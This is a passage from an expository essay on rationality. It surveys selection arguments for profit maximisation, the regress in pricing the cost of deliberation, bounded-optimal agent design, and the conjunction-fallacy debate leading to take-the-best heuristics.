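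Winter concluded that economists have to study what firms do. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, still held that an evolutionary approach requires some engagement with the realities of business.

### Two gamblers and a firm that fails

It is doubtful that selection would favour maximisers even if it had enough variety and time, although these objections leave that possibility open. In one simple bet, a gambler can stake any share of her money at even odds in each round, knowing that she has a 60% chance of winning. To maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything every time, because each euro staked returns €1.20 on average. After ten rounds her expected wealth is 6.2 times what she started with, but she has only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of having any money left.

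Another gambler stakes a fixed share *f* of his money in each round. Over many rounds his wealth grows at a rate of

$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest at *f* = 0.2, at about 2% a round. The engineer John Kelly published the general rule in 1956. The table shows what happens to €100 over a hundred rounds, assuming the typical gambler wins sixty of them.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth | Typical gambler's wealth |
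|---|---|---|
| 10% | €724 | €450 |
| 20% | €5,050 | €749 |
| 40% | €220,000 | €78 |
| 100% | €8.3 billion | €0 |

Both gamblers maximise expected utility. Her utility is money and his is the logarithm of money, so his bets satisfy the axioms as well as hers do. An economist who arrived after a hundred rounds would find only people like him and could truthfully say that the survivors behave as if they maximised expected utility, even if they were only following a family rule against staking more than a fifth. This does little to support the usual model of the firm, because Friedman suggested that firms perhaps maximise expected money, and maximising expected money ruined the first gambler.

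The result also depends on when the economist observes the players. If a million people stake everything each round, about 6,000 of them are still playing after ten rounds, each with 1,024 times the original stake. Together, these survivors own four times as much as a million people who stake 20% each round. By about the twenty-eighth round, everyone who stakes everything is probably broke. The result also depends on losses carrying over from one round to the next. Someone who received a fresh €100 every morning would do best in the long run to stake all of it.

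The economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner proved something similar about firms in 1999. In their model, a firm's cash reserve rises and falls at random, its owner withdraws money from it, and the firm fails when the reserve runs out. They define profit as the expected total of the owner's withdrawals, with later ones discounted. Because the owner would rather have money sooner, building the reserve beyond a certain level is not worth the wait. A profit-maximising owner therefore withdraws everything above that level, and the firm is certain to fail in finite time.

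For example, suppose a firm's reserve rises by one unit in a good month, which has a 60% chance, and falls by one unit in a bad month. If the owner never leaves more than ten units in the firm, it will always fail after ten bad months in a row. The chance that any given ten months are all bad is about one in 9,500, so the firm will fail sooner or later. If the owner takes nothing out, a firm that starts with ten units has only a 1.7% chance of ever failing. It still has some chance of surviving for ever if it pays the owner less than the 0.2 units a month it earns on average.

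If new firms of both kinds keep opening, the profit-maximising firms eventually fail while some of the others last, until nearly all the firms in business are ones that don't maximise profits. The owners of the failed firms have not necessarily made a mistake, because they wanted money early and got it. Survival and profit are different goals, so an economist cannot infer from a firm's survival that it maximises profits.

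### When accurate beliefs win

The gamblers faced fixed odds, but traders in a market set the odds by betting against one another. Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied such a market in 1992. They showed that if all traders save the same share of their wealth, one who has accurate beliefs and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth ends up with almost everything. If nobody invests in this way, traders with accurate beliefs can lose to traders with false ones. The table of bets suggests why. Someone who knows that the chance of winning is 60% and stakes everything each time goes broke, while someone who wrongly believes it is 55%, and therefore stakes 10%, gets steadily richer.

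Alvaro Sandroni obtained a result in 2000 that is more favourable to accurate beliefs. He let traders choose how much to save and found that, if they are equally patient, those who predict accurately drive out those who do not. Blume and Easley generalised this in 2006. They assumed that the economy neither shrinks to nothing nor grows without limit, and that markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. Attitudes to risk then make no difference to who survives. In the simplest case, where the same chances apply in every period and beliefs stay fixed, each trader *i* has a survival index:

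$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_{ik}}$$

Here *β*ᵢ is the trader's discount factor, which is closer to 1 for more patient traders, the *p*ₖ are the true probabilities of the events, and the *q*ᵢₖ are the trader's estimates of them. The sum measures the error in those estimates and is zero if they are accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

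Suppose that an event has a 60% chance, that Ann knows this, and that Bob thinks it is 50%. Bob's error lowers his index by 0.02. If both have a discount factor of 0.95, Ann ends up with all the wealth. If Bob's discount factor is 0.98 instead, his index is about −0.040 and Ann's is −0.051, so Bob ends up with all the wealth. Markets can therefore select for patience at the expense of accuracy.

Blume and Easley found that traders who learn can also survive. Other things being equal, traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule do well if they gave the truth some weight at the start, and among them, those with fewer unknowns to estimate win. But these results can fail when markets are incomplete. For instance, a trader with false beliefs may save more because of them and so outlast better-informed rivals.

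These theorems are the best support for the claim about selection, but they apply to small worlds. Traders cannot trade a claim on a use for the firm's new product that nobody has imagined, so the market for that product is incomplete. They also could not have given that use any weight at the start.

### Animals that seem to choose inconsistently

Biologists have more reason than economists to expect optimal behaviour, since natural selection has had far longer to work. According to Bhui and colleagues, theorists have derived the standard axioms of choice from evolutionary models. Yet in 2014 John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate transitivity, because the food in front of it may indicate what will be available next.

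An animal might get ten units of energy from nuts, nine from berries and eight from grubs. Where nuts and berries occur together, rivals will take whatever it leaves, so it eats the nuts. Rivals are also present where berries and grubs occur together, so it eats the berries. Where nuts and grubs occur together, there are no rivals, but the grubs will soon burrow out of reach. The animal eats the grubs first and then the nuts, for a total of eighteen units. An observer who records only its first choices will find that it prefers nuts to berries, berries to grubs and grubs to nuts.

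This does not refute the axiom of ordering. In the last case the animal was really choosing between grubs followed by nuts, worth eighteen units, and nuts alone, worth ten. Once the observer describes the options that way, the inconsistency disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many supposed violations come from misapplying the axiom, which concerns preferences at a single moment. It also accepts that intransitive choices over time may be rational, and cites this work.

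This defence is dangerous because anyone free to redescribe the options can make any behaviour look consistent. Zeckhauser joked that rationalists would always be creative enough to find a rational explanation for a shop that failed to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The redescription therefore needs its own evidence, which is easy to get here. If a researcher stops the grubs from burrowing, the animal should no longer need to eat them first, and if she also lets in rivals, it should switch to the nuts.

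Tim Fawcett and colleagues, also in 2014, argued that decision rules evolved in environments where conditions vary from place to place and good or bad spells tend to last, and that such rules can make animals choose badly in simple experiments. Suppose food appears at one of two sites, with an 80% chance that it will be at the same site next time. An animal that always returns to where the food last was finds it 80% of the time, which is the best it can do. Now suppose an experimenter places the food at random, with a 60% chance each time that it will be at the left-hand site. The same rule succeeds only 52% of the time, although always going left would succeed 60% of the time.

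The animal in the experiment gets less food than it could, so describing its options more fully cannot show that its behaviour is optimal. The axioms are not at fault either, because they do not specify what an animal should believe about where the food will be. The mistake would be to assume that a good rule produced by selection must be optimal wherever it is tested.

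## The cost of thinking and the regress it starts, 1952–1996

Economists who used the as-if argument hoped that competition or practice would make up for people's limits. Another way to keep the ideal is to treat the limits as costs and maximise again. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in keeping both down. If an agent that thinks for a time *t* ends up choosing the act *a*ₜ, it should pick the *t* that maximises

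$$E[u(a_t)] - c(t)$$

where *c*(*t*) is the cost of the thinking.

With this adjustment, an apparent mistake can turn out to be sensible. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued similarly that a method of choosing might be superior even if it sometimes violates transitivity, once we count how hard the options are to evaluate.

### When to stop looking

In 1961 the economist George Stigler analyzed a closely related cost, the time buyers spend visiting sellers when they don't know which is cheapest. In his model, a buyer should add visits until the expected saving from one more is no greater than its cost. Stigler had the buyer choose the number of visits in advance, while later economists let the searcher decide after each offer whether to continue.

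Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look costs 0.02. The best of *n* offers is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so a searcher who must fix the number in advance should choose six, which leaves her 0.737 after costs. She can do better by deciding as she goes. If her best offer so far is *z*, the next one beats it with probability 1 − *z*, and by (1 − *z*)/2 on average when it does. She should stop when the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost:

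$$\frac{(1-z)^2}{2} = 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = 1-\sqrt{2 \times 0.02} = 0.8$$

She therefore takes the first offer of at least 0.8. On average, she looks five times and accepts an offer of 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs.

Her rule has the form of satisficing, and an observer could not tell her from a house seller whose aspiration level was 0.8. But she calculated her threshold from the distribution of offers, and if that distribution changes without her noticing, the threshold can be disastrous. The table shows her average payoff after costs when offers still start at 0 but have a different upper limit. The last column is for a searcher who also starts at 0.8 but lowers his threshold by 0.02 after each offer he refuses.

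| Highest possible offer | Best threshold | Result with the best threshold | Result of keeping 0.8 | Result of starting at 0.8 and lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.82 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

When the highest offer falls to 0.81, only one offer in 81 reaches 0.8. The searcher who keeps her old threshold pays 1.62 on average to get an offer worth about half that. If the highest offer fell below 0.8, she would never stop. The searcher who lowers his threshold loses almost nothing in the original market and comes close to the best result in the poorer one, although he knows neither distribution. His rule doesn't help when offers improve, because he never raises his threshold. His step of 0.02 is also arbitrary, and with much smaller steps he would do nearly as badly in the poorer market as she does.

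A maximiser could also protect herself by treating the range of offers as unknown and learning about it as she searches. She would then have to assign probabilities to all the possible ranges and do a much longer calculation. Stigler's theory counts the cost of gathering information but leaves out the cost of this calculation, which Good's proposal requires her to include.

### Deciding how long to decide

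Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) gives an example in which a person has all the information she needs and the only difficulty is working out what it implies. She can have $100, or take a gamble that pays $200 if a 500-digit number written in front of her is not prime and nothing if it is. An agent with unlimited computation would know at once what to do, but she has to work it out or guess.

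Suppose she thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not. Both options are then worth $100 on average, and a perfect test would raise that to $150, so she should be willing to pay up to $50 for one. But she may recall that primes are rare among large numbers. Only about one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime. If somebody picked this one at random, she should take the gamble without testing, since the test is worth only about nine cents. She had to think about prime numbers to find out how much thinking was worth, and she could not have known in advance whether that would justify the effort.

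If finding the best act takes a decision maker too much effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that she can find the best amount of thinking with no effort. *Cognitive Economics* describes deciding how long to think as almost always strictly harder than the original decision. If we count the effort of that second decision too, a regress starts, because she then has to decide how much effort to put into it, and so on.

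Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the levels with saving for retirement. In the problem *D*₀, a person chooses how much to save this year. *D*₁ adds the procedures she might use to choose the amount, and *D*₂ adds ways of choosing among those procedures. Each new level improves on the previous one by including thinking that it left out, so there is no obvious place to stop.

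Savage's example of betting on a remote digit of π raises the same difficulty, and Good later offered him a partial solution. The bettor imagines an accomplice who knows the digit and has told her only part of what he knows. She can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows, rather than about whether the digit is a 7, without contradicting mathematics. This lets her bet coherently on the digit before computing it, but does not determine how long she should keep computing.

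Winter raised the regress in a 1975 essay on optimisation and evolution in the theory of the firm, and Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser wrote a paper on it in 1988. Some later work tries to show that, above a certain level, the best option at every level leads to the same act, so the extra levels make no difference. If every sensible way of thinking about the prime number ends with taking the gamble, she can take it without settling how much thought it deserved. But somebody has to prove this for each kind of problem, and the person deciding usually doesn't have the proof.

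The economist John Conlisk brought the problem to wider attention in 1996. He advised analysing the original decision and the decision about how much to think, and ignoring the higher levels. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but it doesn't explain why someone who cannot solve the first problem should be able to solve the second. Experience might explain it. A doctor who sees similar cases every day could learn by trial and error that ten minutes is about right for each. This works only if the best amount of thought stays roughly the same from case to case and the cases remain hard enough that she keeps needing it. When surroundings change, a lesson about how long to think can go out of date, just as a price threshold can.

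### What Lipman proved

Lipman asked whether any model could include every way an agent might improve her decision without an infinite regress. He starts with a set of acts, *D*₀, and a set *S*₀ of everything the agent is unsure of about them. He treats computation as learning which states to eliminate, and some of these states may be logically impossible. Before the agent has tested the 500-digit number, for example, she treats "it is prime" and "it is not prime" as two states of the world, though one of them contradicts arithmetic.

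He then adds every procedure that she could use to reduce her uncertainty. A procedure is a plan that begins with an act or a computation and, after each possible result, prescribes another computation or an act. The new options bring new uncertainties, such as whether her calculator can handle a number that long, and these lead to further procedures:

$$D_{n+1} = \mathcal{D}(S_n)$$

Here 𝒟(*S*ₙ) is the set of all procedures for dealing with the uncertainties in *S*ₙ, including the option of acting at once. The regress ends if the sequence reaches a *fixed point*, where another step adds nothing new. A fixed point is a set of options *D* for which *D* = 𝒟(*S*), where *S* contains all her uncertainty about the options in *D*.

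In general, the sequence *D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃ and so on does not reach a fixed point, even if it goes on for ever. For example, a procedure might begin with a computation whose answer can be any whole number *n*, and continue with one that first becomes available at level *n*. It has only two steps, but no finite level contains it. Lipman therefore extends the sequence past all the finite levels, using transfinite numbers, which continue counting beyond the whole numbers. He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point if there is a limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on.

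Lipman describes the sequence of levels as the economist's way of finding a complete model of the options as the agent sees them, not as steps the agent herself goes through. Once the model is complete, he argues, we have to assume that she takes the option that looks best to her, since nothing else could explain her choice. This answers the charge that such models contradict themselves, because someone can have limited rationality and still choose optimally given her limits.

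The result settles much less about how people decide. Lipman says that his proof does not show how to construct the model for a given person. It takes her perceptions as given, and they may depend on details that the ideal ignores. He imagines a player with 45,000 strategies, the first of which is always worse than another. She will probably notice this if the better one is second on the list, but she may well miss it if the better one is in row 20,000. A theory that predicted her choice would have to explain what she notices, and Lipman leaves that problem open.

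An "optimal" choice here is the one that looks best to the agent, which may still be a bad decision. Someone who turns down the gamble because she is convinced that every 500-digit number ending in 7 is prime has chosen optimally in this sense. Under the theorem, limited agents can still be described as maximisers, but maximisation can't be used to measure how well they decide.

Thorstad also objects that a model with transfinitely many levels has little to do with the problems limited agents face, and he doubts that an act is rational whenever a rational procedure produces it. In his example, a traveller decides to book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely acceptable one near the top of her price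 range. Her way of searching may have been sensible, but she would probably switch to the cheaper room if she saw the two side by side. Economists who count the cost of thinking can explain why she searched as she did. Thorstad thinks we should assess the search and the booking separately, so that we can praise one without having to praise the other.

### Choosing a program instead of a decision

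Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they built programs that had to act on time. In 1987 Eric Horvitz worked on algorithms that produce a rough answer quickly and improve it for as long as they run. Such a program can estimate as it runs how much another second of computing would improve its answer, and stop when the improvement is worth less than the delay. Many chess programs search similarly, looking one move ahead, then two, then three, so that they always have a move ready. But estimating the value of the next computation also takes time, and in practice programmers use a quick estimate without knowing whether it is the best one.

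Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), trace the regress to what Good proposed to optimise. Under his cost-adjusted principle, which by 1971 he was calling Type II rationality, Good wanted the best course of thinking for each decision, but an agent would have to find that course by thinking. Russell and Subramanian instead have a designer choose a program once, before the agent meets any of its problems. Any thinking the program does about its own thinking is part of what the designer chose.

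Let *M* be a machine and *L*ₘ the set of all programs that it can run. **E** is a set of environments in which the agent might find itself, each with a probability *p*(*E*). *U* measures how good a history of the world is, and *h*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the history that results when program *l* runs on *M* in *E*. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U\big(h(l, M, E)\big)$$

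A program's score needs no separate term for time spent thinking. If the program is still computing when its chess clock runs out, it loses the game, which lowers its score.

Bounded optimality differs from the ideal only in maximizing over programs instead of moves. The ideal agent makes the best possible move at every moment, which no program can do in chess under tournament rules. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them must have the highest expected score against a given group of grandmasters, so a bounded-optimal program exists by definition, although nobody knows which one it is.

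Limiting the choice to programs can even improve the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. If players with unlimited computing power know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that if each player is a simple machine, with fewer internal states than some exponential function of the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. These players are hard to describe as falling short of an ideal, since their limits can leave both better off.

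### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with three decision rules. The quick rule takes two seconds to produce an answer worth 0.2, the medium rule takes five seconds for 0.5, and the slow rule takes seven seconds for 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it does, the agent uses the best answer it has, or gets nothing if no rule has finished.

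An agent that runs the rules in order has the quick answer after two seconds and the medium one after seven. The slow rule would finish too late, after fourteen. The deadline falls between the second and seventh seconds half the time, and after the seventh 30% of the time, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other program made from these rules is worth more, though running the medium rule alone is worth the same. The middle column below gives the values for this deadline, and the other two give the same programs' values if deadlines become shorter or longer.

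| Program | Deadline within 4 seconds | Deadline within 10 seconds | Deadline within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium rule only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow rule only | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quick, then medium, then slow | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.435 |

A designer who expects deadlines within ten seconds has no reason to prefer the full sequence of three rules to the medium rule alone. But if the deadlines shorten to four seconds, the medium rule never finishes, whereas the full sequence is the best or nearly the best program in every column. The medium rule and the full sequence are both bounded-optimal for the middle column, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

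Russell and Subramanian found a similar advantage in a simulated mail sorter. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives, or the letter goes to a reject bin. They gave it forty hypothetical neural networks, with the slower ones more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as the gaps between letters became more irregular. The size of these gains depends on the accuracy curve, which the researchers assumed, but any program that produces a rough answer early loses less when time runs out unexpectedly.

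They also showed how to build a program without knowing the deadlines. It runs the best program for a one-second limit, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. With the three rules, it does nothing in the first slot, runs the quick rule in the next two and the slow rule in the fourth. On a machine four times as fast, it has the slow rule's answer after 2.75 seconds, and at every moment its answer is at least as good as that of the program designed for ten-second deadlines on the original machine. To make up for not knowing the deadlines, the designer therefore needs a machine at most four times as fast. This works if the agent receives a signal when the deadline comes. If the answer instead loses value steadily with delay, the designer must also supply an aspiration level at which the program stops.

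### What the designer has to know

An agent with a bounded-optimal program avoids the regress because it never has to justify how much it thinks, but its designer cannot avoid it so easily. Russell and Subramanian can efficiently compute the best sequence when the list of rules is short and the deadlines are known. The computer scientist Sanmay Das, who favours bounded optimality as a goal, warns that the design problem is intractable for richer programs. The definition of bounded optimality leaves out the effort the designer spends searching for a program. Including it would bring back Good's problem, because the designer would have to decide how long to search for a better one.

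A faster computer might help the designer search, but she would still need to know which environments to put in **E** and how probable each one is. Das points out that the definition gives no criterion for choosing which problems to expect. In most of their results, Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer knows how good each rule is, how long it takes and when deadlines tend to arrive. They prove that a designer can learn good rules, and estimates of their quality, from enough examples, assuming that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. They leave learning the deadlines for later work.

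They recognise that this assumption is too strict, since an agent that learns may change the cases it later meets. An agent with too small a program might have no lasting best design and would have to rewrite itself as its old program became obsolete. This hardly matters for the mail sorter, because letters keep arriving much as before. But a firm seeking a bounded-optimal program for launching new products could not give its designer a complete **E**, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes of a launch.

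## Errors against a norm, and simple rules that predict better, 1974–2026

People's probability estimates are hard to score because two people who guess whether a new neighbour is a lawyer may know different things about him, so no single probability is correct for both. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman got round this difficulty by using probability theory as the ideal against which to measure judgments. The theory seldom fixes how likely an event is, but it restricts which estimates a person can consistently hold together, so a researcher can catch a mistake without knowing the right answer.

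In "Judgment under Uncertainty" (1974), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often replace a hard question with an easier one. People judge how common suicide is by how readily cases come to mind (*availability*), and whether a man is an engineer by how closely he resembles one (*representativeness*). They estimate a quantity by starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it, usually too little (*anchoring*). Tversky and Kahneman called these shortcuts heuristics and thought they were often useful, but also caused predictable errors, which they called biases. To find a bias, a researcher picks a rule of probability or logic, sets a task in which a heuristic suggests a different answer, and counts the people who break the rule.

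### The Linda problem

For their best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, chose perhaps the simplest rule of all. Two things cannot be more likely to be true together than either is on its own:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second statement cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate" ways of getting people to follow this rule.

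| Version of the question | Who answered | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 students | 82% |
| Same scale, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose a statement to bet on, for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

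When the researchers left out the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule, so the description must have caused the error. Doctors made the same mistake about patients. They tended to think a woman with a blood clot in her lungs was more likely to have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath than to have partial paralysis, because shortness of breath is typical of the condition. On average, 91% of the doctors broke the rule across five such problems.

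One of the experiments avoided the word "probable". A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled twenty times, and students could win $25 if the sequence they had picked turned up. They could pick red-green-red-red-red, or the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence turns up whenever the longer one does. But the longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money picked it. This gave them about an 8% chance of winning instead of about 12%, which lowered their expected winnings by roughly a dollar each.

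### Which norm applies

Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to get rid of most of the errors. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this error. When the researchers also reversed the order of the questions, 11% did.

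The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought the norm was at fault. Some statisticians define probability as a frequency in a long run of cases, and on that view there is no probability that Linda in particular is a bank teller. Gigerenzer (1991) concluded that people who choose the second statement have not broken any rule of probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, called this "normative agnosticism" and found it far too permissive. They argued that someone who gives a probability of 99% to an event and also 99% to its not happening has made a mistake. They added that most people would find it meaningful to say that a particular man is less likely to die within a week than within a year.

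Gigerenzer (1996) made a better argument in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, that researchers apply the conjunction rule without asking what people take the question to mean. In ordinary English "probable" can mean plausible. He also cited studies suggesting that 20% to 50% of participants understand "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't active in the feminist movement. People who read it that way are working out what the speaker must mean, as sensible listeners do all the time, and they can choose the other statement without breaking the rule.

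Researchers can check how people read a question, though. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 doctors, and 60 had understood each symptom as one of those the patient might have. The "whether or not" wording makes clear that Linda could still be a feminist, yet 57% broke the rule. Misreading may well account for part of the original 85%, but it can't explain why students bet on the longer sequence of dice rolls.

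Gigerenzer also complained that the heuristics were too vague to explain anything. A researcher can attribute the error to representativeness if people give too little weight to how common engineers are, and to anchoring if they give too much. Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness can be measured separately. They had asked one group to rank statements about Linda by how well she fitted them and another group to rank the same statements by probability, and the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). This makes the hypothesis testable, but it doesn't show what steps people go through when they judge a resemblance, which was Gigerenzer's main question.

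The two sides also explained the effect of frequencies differently. According to Kahneman and Tversky, people who estimate numbers of people and see both questions together notice that one group is part of the other. To test this, they asked one group of students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and a separate group how many were feminist bank tellers. The typical estimate was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and above 50 for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer objected that no individual had contradicted himself. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was like denying that a trial can show one drug to be more effective than another because no patient has taken both.

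Kahneman then ran three experiments with Gigerenzer's collaborator Ralph Hertwig, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig suspected that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone who is either a bank teller or a feminist, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes both groups, and he proposed clearer wordings. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the average estimates in the table, which are out of 100 women like Linda. Different people answered each question.

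| How many are … | Alongside one other category | On its own | After ranking it among five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| bank tellers *and* feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| bank tellers *and are* feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| bank tellers *who are* feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |

Hertwig's wordings removed the error only when people had no other category to compare. Kahneman argued that people analyse a category more carefully when they see it in isolation, and go by resemblance when they have to compare it with others. He and Hertwig still disagreed when the project ended. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the work with 1,032 people. The Linda effect again appeared when the question used frequencies, and they found no support for Hertwig's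 account of "and". In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, however, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) found that a significantly smaller share of people made the error when they had even a mild financial incentive. People do make the error, but how many make it depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

### What incoherence costs

Violating an axiom might be harmless. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), point out that coherent beliefs can be disastrous. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 99% chance that it does not is coherent. South Africa's government held a similar belief and did not introduce a timely treatment programme, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. Someone who put the chances at 99.9% that HIV causes AIDS and 1% that it does not would be incoherent, because the two add up to more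 than 100%, but would have supported the treatment.

The usual argument for coherence is the *money pump*. Suppose a man prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and will pay a little for each improvement. A trader can sell him *B* for *C*, then *A* for *B*, then *C* for *A*, which leaves him with *C* again and less money. Arkes and his colleagues found 107 articles on the subject but no case of a person being continually exploited in this way.

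They also looked at *preference reversals*. A woman may choose a lottery ticket with a high chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet price the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the second ticket for $5, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy that one back for $3. She then has no ticket and has lost $2. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost anything as a result. In one, reversals fell from a third of choices to fewer than 5% after nine rounds of such trading. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

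These results make it unlikely that many people are money pumps in daily life. They are much weaker evidence that coherence doesn't matter, because almost none of the 1,036 articles measured whether people lost anything by being incoherent. In three of the four that did, people reversed their preferences less often once it cost them money. In the fourth, people reversed them as rarely as before but lost 39% less each time. The people in these experiments also had very good conditions for learning, because a trader took their money immediately and repeatedly. Harvard professors who spend less than an hour on their retirement plans get no such feedback. People can also lose money without a trader exploiting them, as the students who bet on the longer sequence did.

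Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked for harm from inconsistent beliefs in a more important decision, whether to be screened for prostate cancer with a PSA test. They found no sign that men with inconsistent beliefs were less accurate or worse off. However, the men's beliefs about the pros and cons of the test did not explain whether they reported having it, so bad beliefs could have done little harm through this decision.

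### Take-the-best

Arkes and his colleagues would rather judge a rule by its ecological rationality, meaning how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it. A researcher who does this needs environments with right answers. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein had used one in "Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way" (1996), where the task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know can go by cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. The *validity* of a cue is

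$$v = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

where *R* is the number of pairs in which the city with the feature is the larger one and *W* the number in which it is the smaller one. Pairs in which both cities have the feature, or neither does, are left out. Being the national capital had a validity of 1, hosting major trade fairs 0.91, having a top football team 0.87 and being a state capital 0.77.

Under their rule, take-the-best, a person goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities, and picks the city that has the feature. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she picks that one without looking at any other cue. If she has heard of both Cologne and Wiesbaden, she moves on to trade fairs, because neither city is the national capital. Cologne hosts big ones and Wiesbaden doesn't, so she correctly picks Cologne, without considering that Wiesbaden is a state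 capital, which would have counted in its favour. But the rule also leads her to pick Leverkusen over Wiesbaden, which is much larger, because neither hosts major trade fairs and only Leverkusen has a top football team.

In take-the-best, lower-ranked cues can never outweigh a higher-ranked one, so a person using the rule resembles an agent who violates the continuity axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists can represent take-the-best mathematically if they give up that axiom.

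Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying amounts of knowledge about 83 cities and compared take-the-best with rules that combine all the cues. One of these was multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that minimises the squared error on the known data. Take-the-best and regression were each right about 66% of the time, and take-the-best looked up far fewer cues. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the cues' validities from the same cities they used for the comparison. The result therefore shows how well take-the-best summarises known data, which may be a poor guide to how well it predicts new data.

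Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein separated these two questions in 1999. They took twenty data sets, on subjects from house prices to school drop-out rates, and split each in half at random. They fitted the rules to one half and tested them on both. *Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all the same weight.

| Rule | Average number of cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
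|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the data it had learned from and worst on the new data. The margin is only three percentage points, and other methods are harder to beat than regression. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with several general learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees, and found that it did well but not noticeably better. Similar performance is still surprising for a rule that uses only two or three cues.

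### Why a biased rule can predict better

Statisticians explain such results by splitting a forecast's expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far the average forecast would be from the truth if the forecaster repeated the exercise with many different samples of data. This sense of "bias" is unrelated to breaking an axiom. Variance is how much the forecasts would differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

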